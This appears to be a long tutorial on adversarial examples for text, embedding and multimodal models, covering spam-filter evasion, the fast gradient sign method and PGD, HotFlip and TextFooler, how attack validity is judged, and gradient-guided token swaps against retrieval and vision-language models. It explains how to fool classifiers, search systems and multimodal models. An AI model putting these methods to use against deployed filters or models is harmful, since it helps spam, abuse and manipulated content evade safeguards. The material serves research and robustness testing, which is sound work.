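# Adversarial Examples Beyond Image Classifiers: Inputs That Fool Text, Embedding and Multimodal Models

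## What adversarial examples are and what changes outside images

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered or built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the standard example, an attacker changes each pixel of a photograph by an amount too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had named the object correctly now names something else. Other adversarial examples include a spam email padded with innocent words, a news story with one wrong letter, a web page written to appear in searches it does not answer, and a picture that makes a chatbot describe things that are not in it.

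The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines adversarial examples as inputs that resemble an original sample, by some measure of distance, but change the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. How close the resemblance must be is disputed. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) call it a misconception that the change should be as small as possible. A spammer, for example, wants the filter to be as wrong as possible within a perturbation budget, which is a limit on how much the message can change and still sell something. The smallest edit that gets past the filter is of no interest to the spammer. Biggio and Roli therefore measure a model's security by the worst result within a stated budget, and treat the smallest successful change as a measure of its sensitivity.

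### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's weights to compute gradients, which show whether to increase or decrease each number in the input to raise the model's error. Under NIST's definition, the attacker also knows the training data and architecture. NIST studies attackers with this much knowledge to test systems against the worst case.

A black-box attacker has no access to the model's weights. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) divides black-box attacks by the information available to the attacker, and *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of such attacks, uses much the same division. If a model returns scores, such as a probability for each class, the attacker can change one input number slightly, see how the score changes, and estimate the gradient from the difference. A crude version of this takes two queries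 per input number, or 2,000 queries for an input of 1,000 numbers.

Other models return only a label. A tiny change to the input then usually leaves the output the same, so the attacker has to work from the border between labels. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack starts from an input that already gets a wrong label, such as an image of random noise. Each step tries a random sideways move and then a small move towards the original image, and keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. Over many steps, the input moves along the border until it looks like the original. On 250 ImageNet photographs, against the ResNet-50 network, the median squared distortion was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the Carlini and Wagner attack, both strong white-box attacks. Without access to scores, the attacker needed more queries but found changes of similar size.

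The remaining route needs no queries to the target. The attacker prepares the example on a surrogate model and relies on transfer, which occurs when an adversarial example made for one model also works on another. In 2017 attackers usually trained the surrogate on data like the target's, but today they can often download a suitable open model.

Real cases mix these, and NIST uses "gray-box" for the range in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. Biggio and Roli add that every attacker knows something about the target. Someone attacking a malware detector, for example, knows what it is for and roughly which changes to a file could affect its analysis. To understand a "black-box" test, a reader therefore also needs to know what each query returned, how many queries the attacker made, and which surrogate (if any) the attacker had.

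### From spam filters to neural networks

Biggio and Roli trace the field to spam filtering in 2004. Naive Bayes, the common filter of the time, gives each word a weight based on how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, then adds up the weights. The total plus a constant is the log-odds that the message is spam, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it is spam to the probability that it is not. A sum is easy to attack because enough small negative weights will outweigh a few large positive ones.

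Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, gave a simulated spammer full knowledge of a spam filter's weights and let it add up to 20 words per message, starting with the most innocent. Of the 481 spam messages in the test collection, between 94 and 165 got through unaltered, depending on how heavily the filter's designers penalised blocking legitimate mail. With the added words, all 481 got through. When the spammer could only replace existing words with synonyms, again up to 20 per message, between 408 and 414 got through.

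Spammers do not normally have the filter's weights, and guessing which words will get past it worked poorly. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes a 2004 experiment in which adding random words got 0.04% of spam messages delivered. But when each email included a hidden image that reported whether the message had arrived, sending 10,000 trial messages to a single user identified a small set of words that got spam past the filter.

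A year later, Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* described a procedure that uses a filter's feedback to find words that help spam get through. It changes a legitimate message into spam word by word until the filter labels it spam, which leaves a message only just on the spam side. It then adds dictionary words to that message one at a time, and any word that makes the filter label it legitimate again is a good word. This would now be called a label-only attack, because it uses only the filter's verdicts, and it came twelve years before the Boundary Attack. Against two filters trained on 490,000 Hotmail messages, adding 30 good words got half of the blocked spam through. An attacker without feedback, who chose words by their frequency in public text collections, needed up to 150.

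Both filters were linear, meaning they added up weights. Many researchers hoped that nonlinear models would be harder to fool, and early evidence supported this. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tried to sneak malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector, and that their most aggressive strategy worked on 0.025% of the files. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) then replaced hand-made tricks with an attack that used the gradient of the classifier's own score. The attack changed a malicious sample step by step to make it look more legitimate, while keeping it within a maximum distance of its starting point. This fooled the nonlinear models. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same attack to show that PDF detectors like theirs were vulnerable too, so the earlier low success rate had reflected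 a weak attack.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were studying what deep networks learn when they found that they could make AlexNet, a leading image classifier, label a range of unrelated pictures "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They named such inputs adversarial examples. They also found that examples made for one model could transfer, meaning that they fooled another model too. On handwritten digits, this happened anywhere from 2% to 87% of the time. Random noise was much less effective. The examples that transferred best to two small neural networks fooled them 48% and 47% of the time, while noise more than twice as large fooled them 5% and 4% of the time.

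The field is often said to begin in 2014 because of this paper. Biggio and Roli dispute that date, and although they are defending their own priority, the spam record supports them. By 2017 researchers were applying the method to text again. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) changed the last letter of "mood" in a story about the Soweto township, and a news classifier's label for the story switched from World, with 57% confidence, to Sci/Tech, with 95%. Attacks on speech systems followed a similar course, and NIST's taxonomy now lists attacks on audio systems and on the text they produce.

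### The gradient attack, step by step

A classifier with weights θ takes an input x and assigns a probability to each possible label. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that is large when the classifier gives the correct label y a low probability. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. Training adjusts θ to make the loss small on fixed data, while an attack keeps θ fixed and adjusts x to make the loss large. The same computation supplies the gradients for both.

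The attacker also needs a budget. For images the common one is a maximum change ε: no pixel value may move by more than ε in either direction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, spent this budget in a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the sign of each component, so every pixel changes by the full amount allowed, in whichever direction increases the loss. If the loss were linear in the input, no other change within the limit could increase it more.

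An example with invented numbers shows why such small changes are enough. A linear classifier has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and gives the right answer with a confidence of 0.60, which is a log-odds of about 0.41. An attacker changes every input by 0.01, and each change shifts the log-odds by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The attacker raises or lowers each input so that every shift lowers the log-odds of the right answer, and the shifts add up to 1.0. The log-odds fall to about −0.59, which is a confidence of 0.36, and the classifier's answer flips. If the attacker chose the directions at random, the shifts would mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 0.03 and a confidence between 0.59 and 0.61.

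In general, the shift is ε times the average weight times the number of inputs, so it can be large even when ε is small if there are enough inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, and adding more increases the shift without increasing the largest change to any single input.

The one-step method is exact for a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Their budget let each pixel change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The changes were visible, but people could still read the digits easily. The method is only approximate for a deep network, but a much stronger digit classifier still got 89.4% of the altered images wrong at the same budget.

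*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described a generally accepted explanation, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly and found that an image and its one-step adversarial version lie in different linear regions of the network, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. The explanation is therefore not literally true, although the effects of many small changes to the input still add up.

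If the surface curves, it pays to take small steps and look again after each one. That is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The attacker computes the gradient at the current point xₜ, takes a step of size α, and applies the projection Π, which moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. With a maximum-change budget, the projection is clipping. A pixel that starts at 0.50 with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01 can reach 0.53 in three steps, and a fourth step in the same direction leaves it at 0.53. The attacker also clips to the range of valid pixel values. To force a particular wrong label, the attacker replaces y with that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

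Since the result can depend on where the search begins, attackers usually start from a random point within the budget and repeat the run. Mądry and colleagues did this 100,000 times for each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They based this on two collections of small images, and acknowledged that there might be isolated points with much higher loss that the search had missed. A failed PGD attack therefore suggests that PGD is unlikely to succeed on that model, but doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists.

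### Tokens, embeddings and models that join pictures to text

Pixels are already numbers, but text has to be converted into numbers in two stages. Software first splits the text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that are often words or parts of words. The model then uses a table to replace each token with an embedding, a list of numbers. Similar inputs have embeddings that lie close together. Later layers combine these embeddings according to context. An encoder is a model, or part of one, that turns an input into an embedding, and many encoders produce one embedding for a whole sentence, passage or picture.

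Closeness has two common measures. The dot product of two embeddings u and v multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results. Cosine similarity divides that by the lengths of both:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity depends only on the directions of two vectors and ranges from −1 to 1. The dot product also depends on their lengths, so doubling every number in v doubles u · v but doesn't change the cosine. A search system that ranks by dot product can therefore place a long embedding above a shorter one that points closer to the query's direction.

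Small edits can move an embedding a long way. Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "past" to "pas!t" in the input to a model that builds word embeddings from characters. The nearest words by cosine similarity were then "pasturing", "pasture" and "pastor", and did not include "past".

Most encoders for search learn by contrastive training. The developer collects pairs that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and processes them in batches. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the first half of pair i and the second half of pair j, the loss for pair i is

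−log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) )

where τ is a constant that sets how sharply differences count. The loss falls when true partners move together and mismatched ones move apart. Nothing in it constrains text that nobody would naturally write. Biggio and colleagues had noticed the equivalent problem in classifiers, whose scores are poorly pinned down wherever there are no training examples.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, uses this method on pictures and captions. It has one encoder for images and one for text, trained on 400 million pairs so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. To classify an image without further training, a user can embed "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and choose the caption whose embedding is closer to the image's.

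A vision-language model writes text about the images it is shown. In a common design, an image encoder (often one from the CLIP family) turns the picture into a few hundred lists of numbers, roughly one for each patch. A small connecting layer converts these into the format of token embeddings. The language model processes them in the same sequence as the tokens of the user's question and writes its answer one token at a time.

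### What changes outside images

Text is discrete, so an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount as they can a pixel. They can compute a gradient for a token's embedding, but a step along it lands between the entries of the embedding table and matches no token. Biggio and colleagues met the same obstacle with PDF files, where gradient descent passes through points that match no real input. Edits to text are also visible, except for those that use hidden or look-alike characters, which software can strip out. The limit on an attack therefore has to count changed words or characters, and someone has to check separately that the meaning survived, because a classifier should change its output when "good" becomes "bad".

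An attacker's goal is harder to define for an embedding model because the output is a list of several hundred numbers, with no label to flip. An error appears only when a system compares that list with others, as when a search engine ranks passages or a filter looks for near-duplicates. The attacker therefore replaces the classification loss with a similarity measure, such as the cosine similarity between a crafted passage and a query it should not answer. Success also depends on the other passages in the collection, since a similarity of 0.7 may rank a passage first in one collection and fiftieth in another.

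Multimodal models take images as input, which lets an attacker perturb pixels again. Every stage from the image to the probability of a written answer is differentiable, so an attacker with the weights can backpropagate from the probability of a chosen sentence through the language model, the connecting layer and the image encoder to each pixel. The loss is the negative log-probability of that sentence, summed over its tokens, and PGD reduces it under the same maximum-change limit as before. The attacker can then use a change that no viewer would notice to select among all the sentences the model can write, rather than among a classifier's fixed list of labels.

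## Setting the goal, the limits and the test of validity

Before running an attack, a tester has to decide which wrong outputs count, which inputs to attack, how far an input may change, how many queries the attack may make, and how to count successes. For text, the reported success rate can depend far more on the limits on change than on the choice of attack.

### Choosing the error, the inputs and the limits

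An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the model gives the label the attacker chose. These are the same when there are only two labels, but with a hundred the targeted attack is much harder, so the two success rates aren't comparable. Attacks on models that write text need other goals. For translation, *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) mentions attacks that try to change every word of the output and others that try to insert chosen keywords.

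Testers normally attack only inputs the model already classifies correctly, because the others need no attack. They may also attack in one direction only. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as classifiers and attacked them only with genuine spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news, because a real attacker wants such messages to pass as harmless. A test that also tried to get ordinary messages flagged as spam would measure false alarms as well as missed detections.

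The budget for a text attack usually has two parts, as *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes. The first is a set of rules that apply before the text is altered, such as which words the attack may change. The second limits the distance between the original and altered texts, which may be measured by counting changed words or characters, or by the cosine similarity of the texts' embeddings. These rules and distances are substitutes for human judgement, which is slow and expensive to collect.

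The number of queries matters because a real service can notice repeated submissions. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports an experiment in which people who tried to fool a sentiment classifier by changing words needed 10.9 queries on average for each success, while some algorithms needed thousands. A limit on submissions might stop those algorithms without stopping the people.

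### Counting successes

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test inputs correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 720 of those 900. The attack success rate is 720/900, or 80%. Accuracy after attack is the share of all test inputs that the classifier still gets right, which is 180/1,000, or 18%.

Suppose a second classifier starts with 600 correct answers and loses 420 of them. Its accuracy after the attack is also 18%, but the attack success rate is 70%. The second classifier looks more robust by success rate, although it gets no more inputs right under attack and far fewer without one. Accuracy after the attack is a(1 − s), where a is the accuracy before the attack and s is the attack success rate, so the third number can be calculated from any two.

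Both measures assume that altering the input does not change its correct label. If an attack turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one and the classifier changes its answer to "negative", the classifier is right, but the tester records a successful attack. Such mistakes make a model look less robust than it is.

### Four limits on altered text

You can't tell from the number of changed words whether a text's meaning stayed the same, so attacks on text need other limits too. Morris and colleagues sort the limits into four kinds and show how a change to Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" can break each one.

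| Limit | What it requires | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The text still means the same | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammar | The change adds no grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | Few characters differ | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | A reader would not think anyone had altered it | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

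The last line means the same as the original, but the first recorded use of "gonna" dates from 1806.

An edit that preserves a text's meaning usually preserves its correct label too. But replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning of a passage and changes the right answer for a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English. Conversely, changing a review's praise for the acting to praise for the script alters the meaning but leaves the review positive. Human studies of validity give different results partly because participants judge the meaning in some studies and the label in others.

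### The 2020 re-evaluation

Morris and colleagues examined two well-known attacks that replace words with synonyms until the classifier makes a mistake. TextFooler, which starts with the words that most influence the classifier, targeted BERT, a leading language model of the time. The texts were long film reviews from IMDB, Yelp reviews, and single sentences from film reviews (the MR dataset). The genetic attack, which combines and mutates candidate texts over many rounds, targeted an older kind of neural network on the IMDB reviews.

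Morris and colleagues took 100 successful examples for each pairing of attack and dataset and collected ten ratings of each from crowd workers. The workers saw the original and altered passages and rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers set the threshold for preserving meaning at 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70. In one successful TextFooler example, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative.

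The wording of the question put to human judges affects their answers. Earlier studies often asked whether two texts were "similar", and people tend to say yes when most of the words match, even if the meaning has changed.

The attacks also did poorly on the other limits. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Judges shown a mixture of original and altered MR sentences told which were which 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

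Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search method but tightened its limits. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between the embeddings of the original and altered texts, and rejected changes that added grammatical errors. They chose both similarity thresholds based on human ratings. The table gives the results against BERT, including those on SNLI and MNLI, two datasets in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

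| Dataset | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, strict limits | Attack success, original limits | Attack success, strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The attack success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% on every dataset. The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop. Removing it raised the rate to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar check raised it by less than two percentage points.

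The same study explains why TextFooler had seemed better than the genetic attack. TextFooler's published success rate was higher, but its limits were also looser. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same limits on MR, the genetic search did slightly better, with success rates of 95.0% against 91.1% under loose limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under strict ones. It also needed far more queries, about 4,430 per input under the strict limits, against 27 for TextFooler's search.

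The result from Morris and colleagues shows that BERT was fairly robust to swaps between words that people accept as synonyms. It does not show that most of TextFooler's original successes were invalid, because a threshold strict enough to keep out most bad replacements will also block some good ones. The attack could only swap words, so the study left open how BERT would cope with paraphrases that preserve meaning.

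### What later readers found

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a study in which 378 people read texts from nine word-based attacks on sentiment classifiers. They gave 71.86% of the altered texts their original label, compared with 88.78% of unaltered ones. The rate varied widely between attacks, and for TextFooler it was 85.9%, which is not significantly below the rate for unaltered texts. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, had reported a similar result on MR, where labels agreed 92% of the time. Most of TextFooler's examples therefore keep their sentiment, so a sentiment classifier that mislabels them has made a real error, even though readers are unsure whether the examples keep their meaning.

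For BAE and CLARE, two attacks that use a language model to propose replacement words, the figure was 55.4%, close to chance. A model filling in "a ___ film" can suggest "terrible" as readily as "wonderful". *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) also concluded that taking the model's first 48 or 50 suggestions does not work without a further limit on word similarity.

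Participants also suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the adversarial texts, compared with 21.43% of the originals. The 60.33% figure may be too high for lightly edited texts, because Dyrmishi and colleagues spread their sample evenly over edits of up to 40% of the words, and suspicion rose with the number of changes. They also disagree with Morris and colleagues about automatic grammar checks. The same checker found errors in 17.7% of the adversarial texts, while people said that 40.6% contained errors that were not in the originals.

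Better algorithms may not solve the whole problem, because the words that influence a sentiment classifier are often the words that carry the sentiment. The people who needed only 10.9 queries changed the classifier's label in about half of their attempts, but other readers found that only 58% of those successes kept the original sentiment.

Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, propose a "real attack success rate" that counts only the successes people accept. If an attack succeeds on 80% of inputs and readers accept 30% of the results, its real rate is 24%. They found that readers rejected up to 70% of the examples from the attacks they tested. They blame the sentence encoders that check similarity, many of which learn from the contexts in which words appear. "Good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts, so they get similar embeddings.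 An attack makes this worse by trying many changes and keeping one that passes the check, which favours changes that the check wrongly passes. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) explores running attacks on the checks to find such errors.

A benchmark's examples must be checked for validity before anyone uses it. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied 14 attack methods to five language tasks and filtered the results. For the word-swapping attacks, software removed examples that failed to transfer between three surrogate models and those with more than 15% of their words changed. Five people then labelled each remaining example, and it stayed only if at least four chose the original label. Filtering reduced TextFooler's success rate on film-review sentences from 95% to 9%, and no attack had a success rate above 11% on any task afterwards.

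The paper's abstract attributes the rejection of around 90% of examples to changed meaning or confused annotators, and *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), which describes a benchmark for Tibetan, repeats this. But the detailed figures show that 60–80% of the examples failed on transfer or on the number of changed words, neither of which tests meaning. Annotators rejected 50–70% of the examples they saw, 30–40% for lack of agreement and 20–30% for a changed label. This agrees with what Herel and colleagues found.

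### Language models as judges of similarity

Recent attacks often replace the sentence encoder with a language model that scores how similar two texts are. Sultana and colleagues accepted an altered text if Llama-3-70B scored it at least 6 out of 10, or if GPT-4o scored it at least 7. Against Llama, a simple version of their attack succeeded on 75% of the messages in one spam collection, and a more elaborate version on 61%. When the researchers read the results, they found that many of the simple version's successes were short fragments of the original message that Llama had still scored highly. The simple version's lead may therefore come from errors in the similarity check.

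Some altered fake news also contained invented scenarios and still scored highly. Some altered hate speech was milder than the original, so a filter may be correct to let it through.

Scores also vary between models. Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, gave seven language models pairs of Wikipedia extracts that differed in one sentence. When each extract was a single sentence and one negated the other, the average score ranged from 18 out of 100 for GPT-4o and Gemma 4 to 52 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the extracts had 15 to 19 sentences and one sentence was negated, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 99% of pairs a score of 90 or more, while GPT-4o scored only 16% that high. Removing the prompt's description of what each score range meant raised Gemma's average for negated sentences from 81 to 91.

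Aksoy and colleagues do not say which model is right. One sentence in nineteen is a small part of a document, but it may decide the correct label. A threshold chosen for one model, prompt and length of text is therefore unsafe to reuse with another. A tester can first check the scores on pairs with known answers, including negated sentences and identical texts, and then have people read a sample of the successful attacks.

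Tests of attacks on vision-language models often use a separate language model to judge whether the attack reached its goal. The attacker alters a picture so that the target model describes it as if it were another picture the attacker has chosen. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) uses a language model to score how closely the resulting description matches a description of the chosen picture, and counts the attack as successful if the score passes a threshold. Its prompt is worded to give high scores when the main subject or the topic matches, and *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) uses nearly the same wording.

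The scoring rubric in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes an instruction to ignore fine details, and assigns 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions that match the subject but lack details. If the target picture shows a dog running on a beach and the model describes a dog on a sofa, the attack might succeed at a threshold of 0.5 and fail at 0.7. A success rate based on these scores is hard to interpret without the threshold and some of the descriptions.

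### The case for looser limits

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that most research on adversarial text sets the wrong limits for security. Someone who posts abuse wants it to get past the filter and still read as abuse to its target, even if the text looks odd. They therefore give priority to fooling the model, preserving the message and using few queries, and treat small changes and fluent text as secondary.

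They tested this with crude edits such as misspellings, stray spaces and unrelated words added to the end. All the attacks targeted BERT, trained on ten datasets for tasks such as spam and hate-speech detection, and used only the labels it output. On hateful and offensive tweets, the crude edits succeeded 72% of the time with about 19 queries, while TextFooler, which swaps words, succeeded 10% of the time with 78. People then rated how well the harmful message survived in toxic texts, from 0 to 2. The crude edits scored 1.98, TextFooler 0.87, and BERT-Attack, another word-swapping method, 0.35. Readers can easily decode a misspelt insult, but an obscure synonym may no longer be insulting.

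This is good evidence that strict limits can understate the risk. The tightened version of TextFooler would reject nearly all of these crude edits, so a filter could do well against that version and still let the crude edits through. But on two collections of spam email, where BERT was more than 99% accurate, the crude edits succeeded only 1.1% and 6.5% of the time, and TextFooler succeeded at most 0.2% of the time.

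The right limits depend on what the attacker needs. Both sides agree that the altered text must still convey the attacker's message, and Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally. Dyrmishi and colleagues make the same point about phishing emails, which fail if awkward wording makes the recipient suspicious.

| Attacker or tester | What has to survive | What can go |
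|---|---|---|
| Someone posting abuse | The abuse, as its readers understand it | Grammar, natural wording, closeness to the original |
| Phisher or writer of fake reviews | The message and a natural appearance | Closeness to the original |
| Student handing in a plagiarised essay | Meaning and grammar | Overlap, which the student wants to reduce |
| Person sharing a pirated document | The content | A natural appearance, since readers know it is altered |
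| Developer checking a model against ordinary variation | The correct label, in text that a user might write | Limits on queries and on access to the weights |

### Passages, images and sound

In a search system, the attacker may edit an existing document or add a new one. For edited documents, *Attack-in-the-Chain* (2024) measures how similar the text is to the original and how badly a language model predicts it (its perplexity). Unnatural text usually has high perplexity, but the perplexity scores of crafted and ordinary documents overlapped so much that a filter would either block many ordinary documents or miss many crafted ones.

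A new passage has no original to resemble, so the budget limits how many passages the attacker may add and how long they may be. A passage is valid if someone who opened it would not find it out of place. The attack success rate is the share of targeted queries for which a crafted passage ranks high enough, for example in the first ten results.

For images, a limit on the change to each pixel still works, because a small enough change leaves the picture showing the same thing. The similarity score for the model's description doesn't measure how visible the change is, so a tester has to report the pixel limit separately. For sound, the usual limit is on the loudness of the added noise relative to the recording. Loud music can hide noise that would be obvious in a pause, so one figure for a whole recording is only a rough guide. Listeners still need to confirm that they hear the original words.

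## Using gradients to choose which words or characters to change

Because tokens are discrete, an attacker can't change them in small steps along the gradient, as with pixels. The attacker can still use the gradient to rank replacement tokens. It gives an estimate of how much the loss would rise if the current token's embedding moved toward that of each replacement, so the attacker can compare all the swaps and then make a promising one.

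### The estimate behind HotFlip

Let e be the embedding of the token at one position, e′ the embedding of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to e. Close to e, the loss changes almost in proportion to the distance moved, which gives the first-order (or Taylor) estimate:

L(e′) − L(e) ≈ g · (e′ − e)

The estimated gain from replacing a token is the dot product of the gradient with the new token's vector minus the old one's. In an invented example with two-number embeddings, the gradient is (0.8, −0.5) and the current token is at (0.2, 0.4). Candidate A, at (0.5, 0.1), differs from the current token by (0.3, −0.3), so its estimated gain is 0.8 × 0.3 + (−0.5) × (−0.3) = 0.39. Candidate B, at (−0.3, −0.6), differs by (−0.5, −1.0), so its estimated gain is −0.40 + 0.50 = 0.10, which makes A the better choice by this estimate.

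In HotFlip, Ebrahimi and colleagues derived this estimate for characters. They wrote each character as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 for the current symbol and a 0 for every other symbol in the alphabet. Changing "d" to "P" subtracts 1 from the "d" entry and adds 1 to the "P" entry, so the estimated gain is the derivative for "P" minus the derivative for "d". If the model looks up embeddings by multiplying the one-hot vector by a table, this difference equals the dot product above, by the chain rule.

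One backward pass gives the gradient at every position, and multiplying these gradients by the embedding table gives an estimate of the effect of swapping in each token at each position. For a 20-token text and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 600,000 possible single swaps. Trying them all would take about 600,000 runs of the model, while estimating them all takes one forward pass, one backward pass and a matrix multiplication.

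### Estimating, shortlisting and testing

The estimate treats the loss as linear, and the error from ignoring its curvature grows roughly with the square of the distance. In the example, B is more than twice as far from the current token as A. Suppose the loss curves upwards equally in every direction, with a second derivative of 1. The true gain is then the estimate plus half the squared distance, which adds 0.09 for A and 0.625 for B. The totals are 0.48 and 0.725, so B is the better swap. If the loss curves downwards by the same amount, A raises the loss by 0.30 and B lowers it by 0.525, so A is the better swap.

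The gradient alone can't distinguish these cases, so the attacker has to run the model. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which searches for tokens that language models mishandle, blames inaccurate estimates in earlier methods on this distance problem. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) deals with it by testing the 50 best-ranked tokens at each position instead of trusting the top one. Most later attacks use some version of this loop:

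1. Run the model on the current text and compute the gradient at each position.
2. Estimate the gain from every permitted swap and shortlist the best.
3. Run the model on each shortlisted text to find its true loss.
4. Keep the best text and repeat until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

With 50 candidates at each of 20 positions, a round needs 1,000 test runs instead of 600,000. The attacker can also check meaning and grammar while shortlisting or testing candidates.

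Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) found in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* that testing more candidate tokens at each position greatly improved their attack. They also tried imitating the image attack by taking a small step along the gradient and then moving to the nearest real token, but this converged more slowly than ranking the whole vocabulary.

A better gradient estimate can also make the attack succeed more often. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) average the gradient over 50 copies of the current text, each with one token changed at random, so that the estimate depends less on any one version of the text. In a test against a search model, removing this averaging cut the success rate from 84.6% to 71.2%.

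### HotFlip on characters and on words

HotFlip added up the estimated gains of successive edits, recomputing the gradient after each one, and did not include the exact test. Because the best single edit may not belong to the best pair, it used a beam search, which keeps several partly edited texts at each stage instead of one. With a beam of 10 and three edits, this takes at most 30 forward and 30 backward passes. Testing every character change would multiply the number of forward passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet.

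The method treats an insertion or deletion as several swaps. Deleting an "o" from "mood", for example, changes the third letter to "d" and the fourth to a blank. Edits that shift more letters add more terms to the estimate, so Ebrahimi and colleagues divided each estimate by the square root of twice the number of swaps to keep the edits comparable.

They attacked a character-based neural network that sorted news stories into four topics. The attack could change up to 10% of the characters, but each changed word had to fall outside the model's vocabulary so that one real word would not become another. To produce a wrong label with at least 50% confidence, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters, or about eight in a 200-character story. About 80% of its edits were swaps, and deletions were twice as common as insertions. With no confidence requirement, swaps alone fooled the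 classifier on 98% of the test set, and the beam search produced many wrong answers with high confidence.

The edits affected people much less than the classifier. Crowd workers labelled 600 stories that the classifier had originally classified correctly, half of which the attack had altered to fool it. Their median accuracy was 87.5% on the clean stories and 85.7% on the altered ones. This is good evidence that the edits preserved the correct topic, although the workers weren't asked whether the full meaning was preserved. The rule against real words also makes the attack easier to detect, because a spelling checker could flag many of the edits.

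Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that character-based models are so fragile because they compute a separate embedding for any string, so a single edit can move a word close to unrelated ones, as happened with "pas!t". A word-based model gives every unfamiliar string the same "unknown" embedding.

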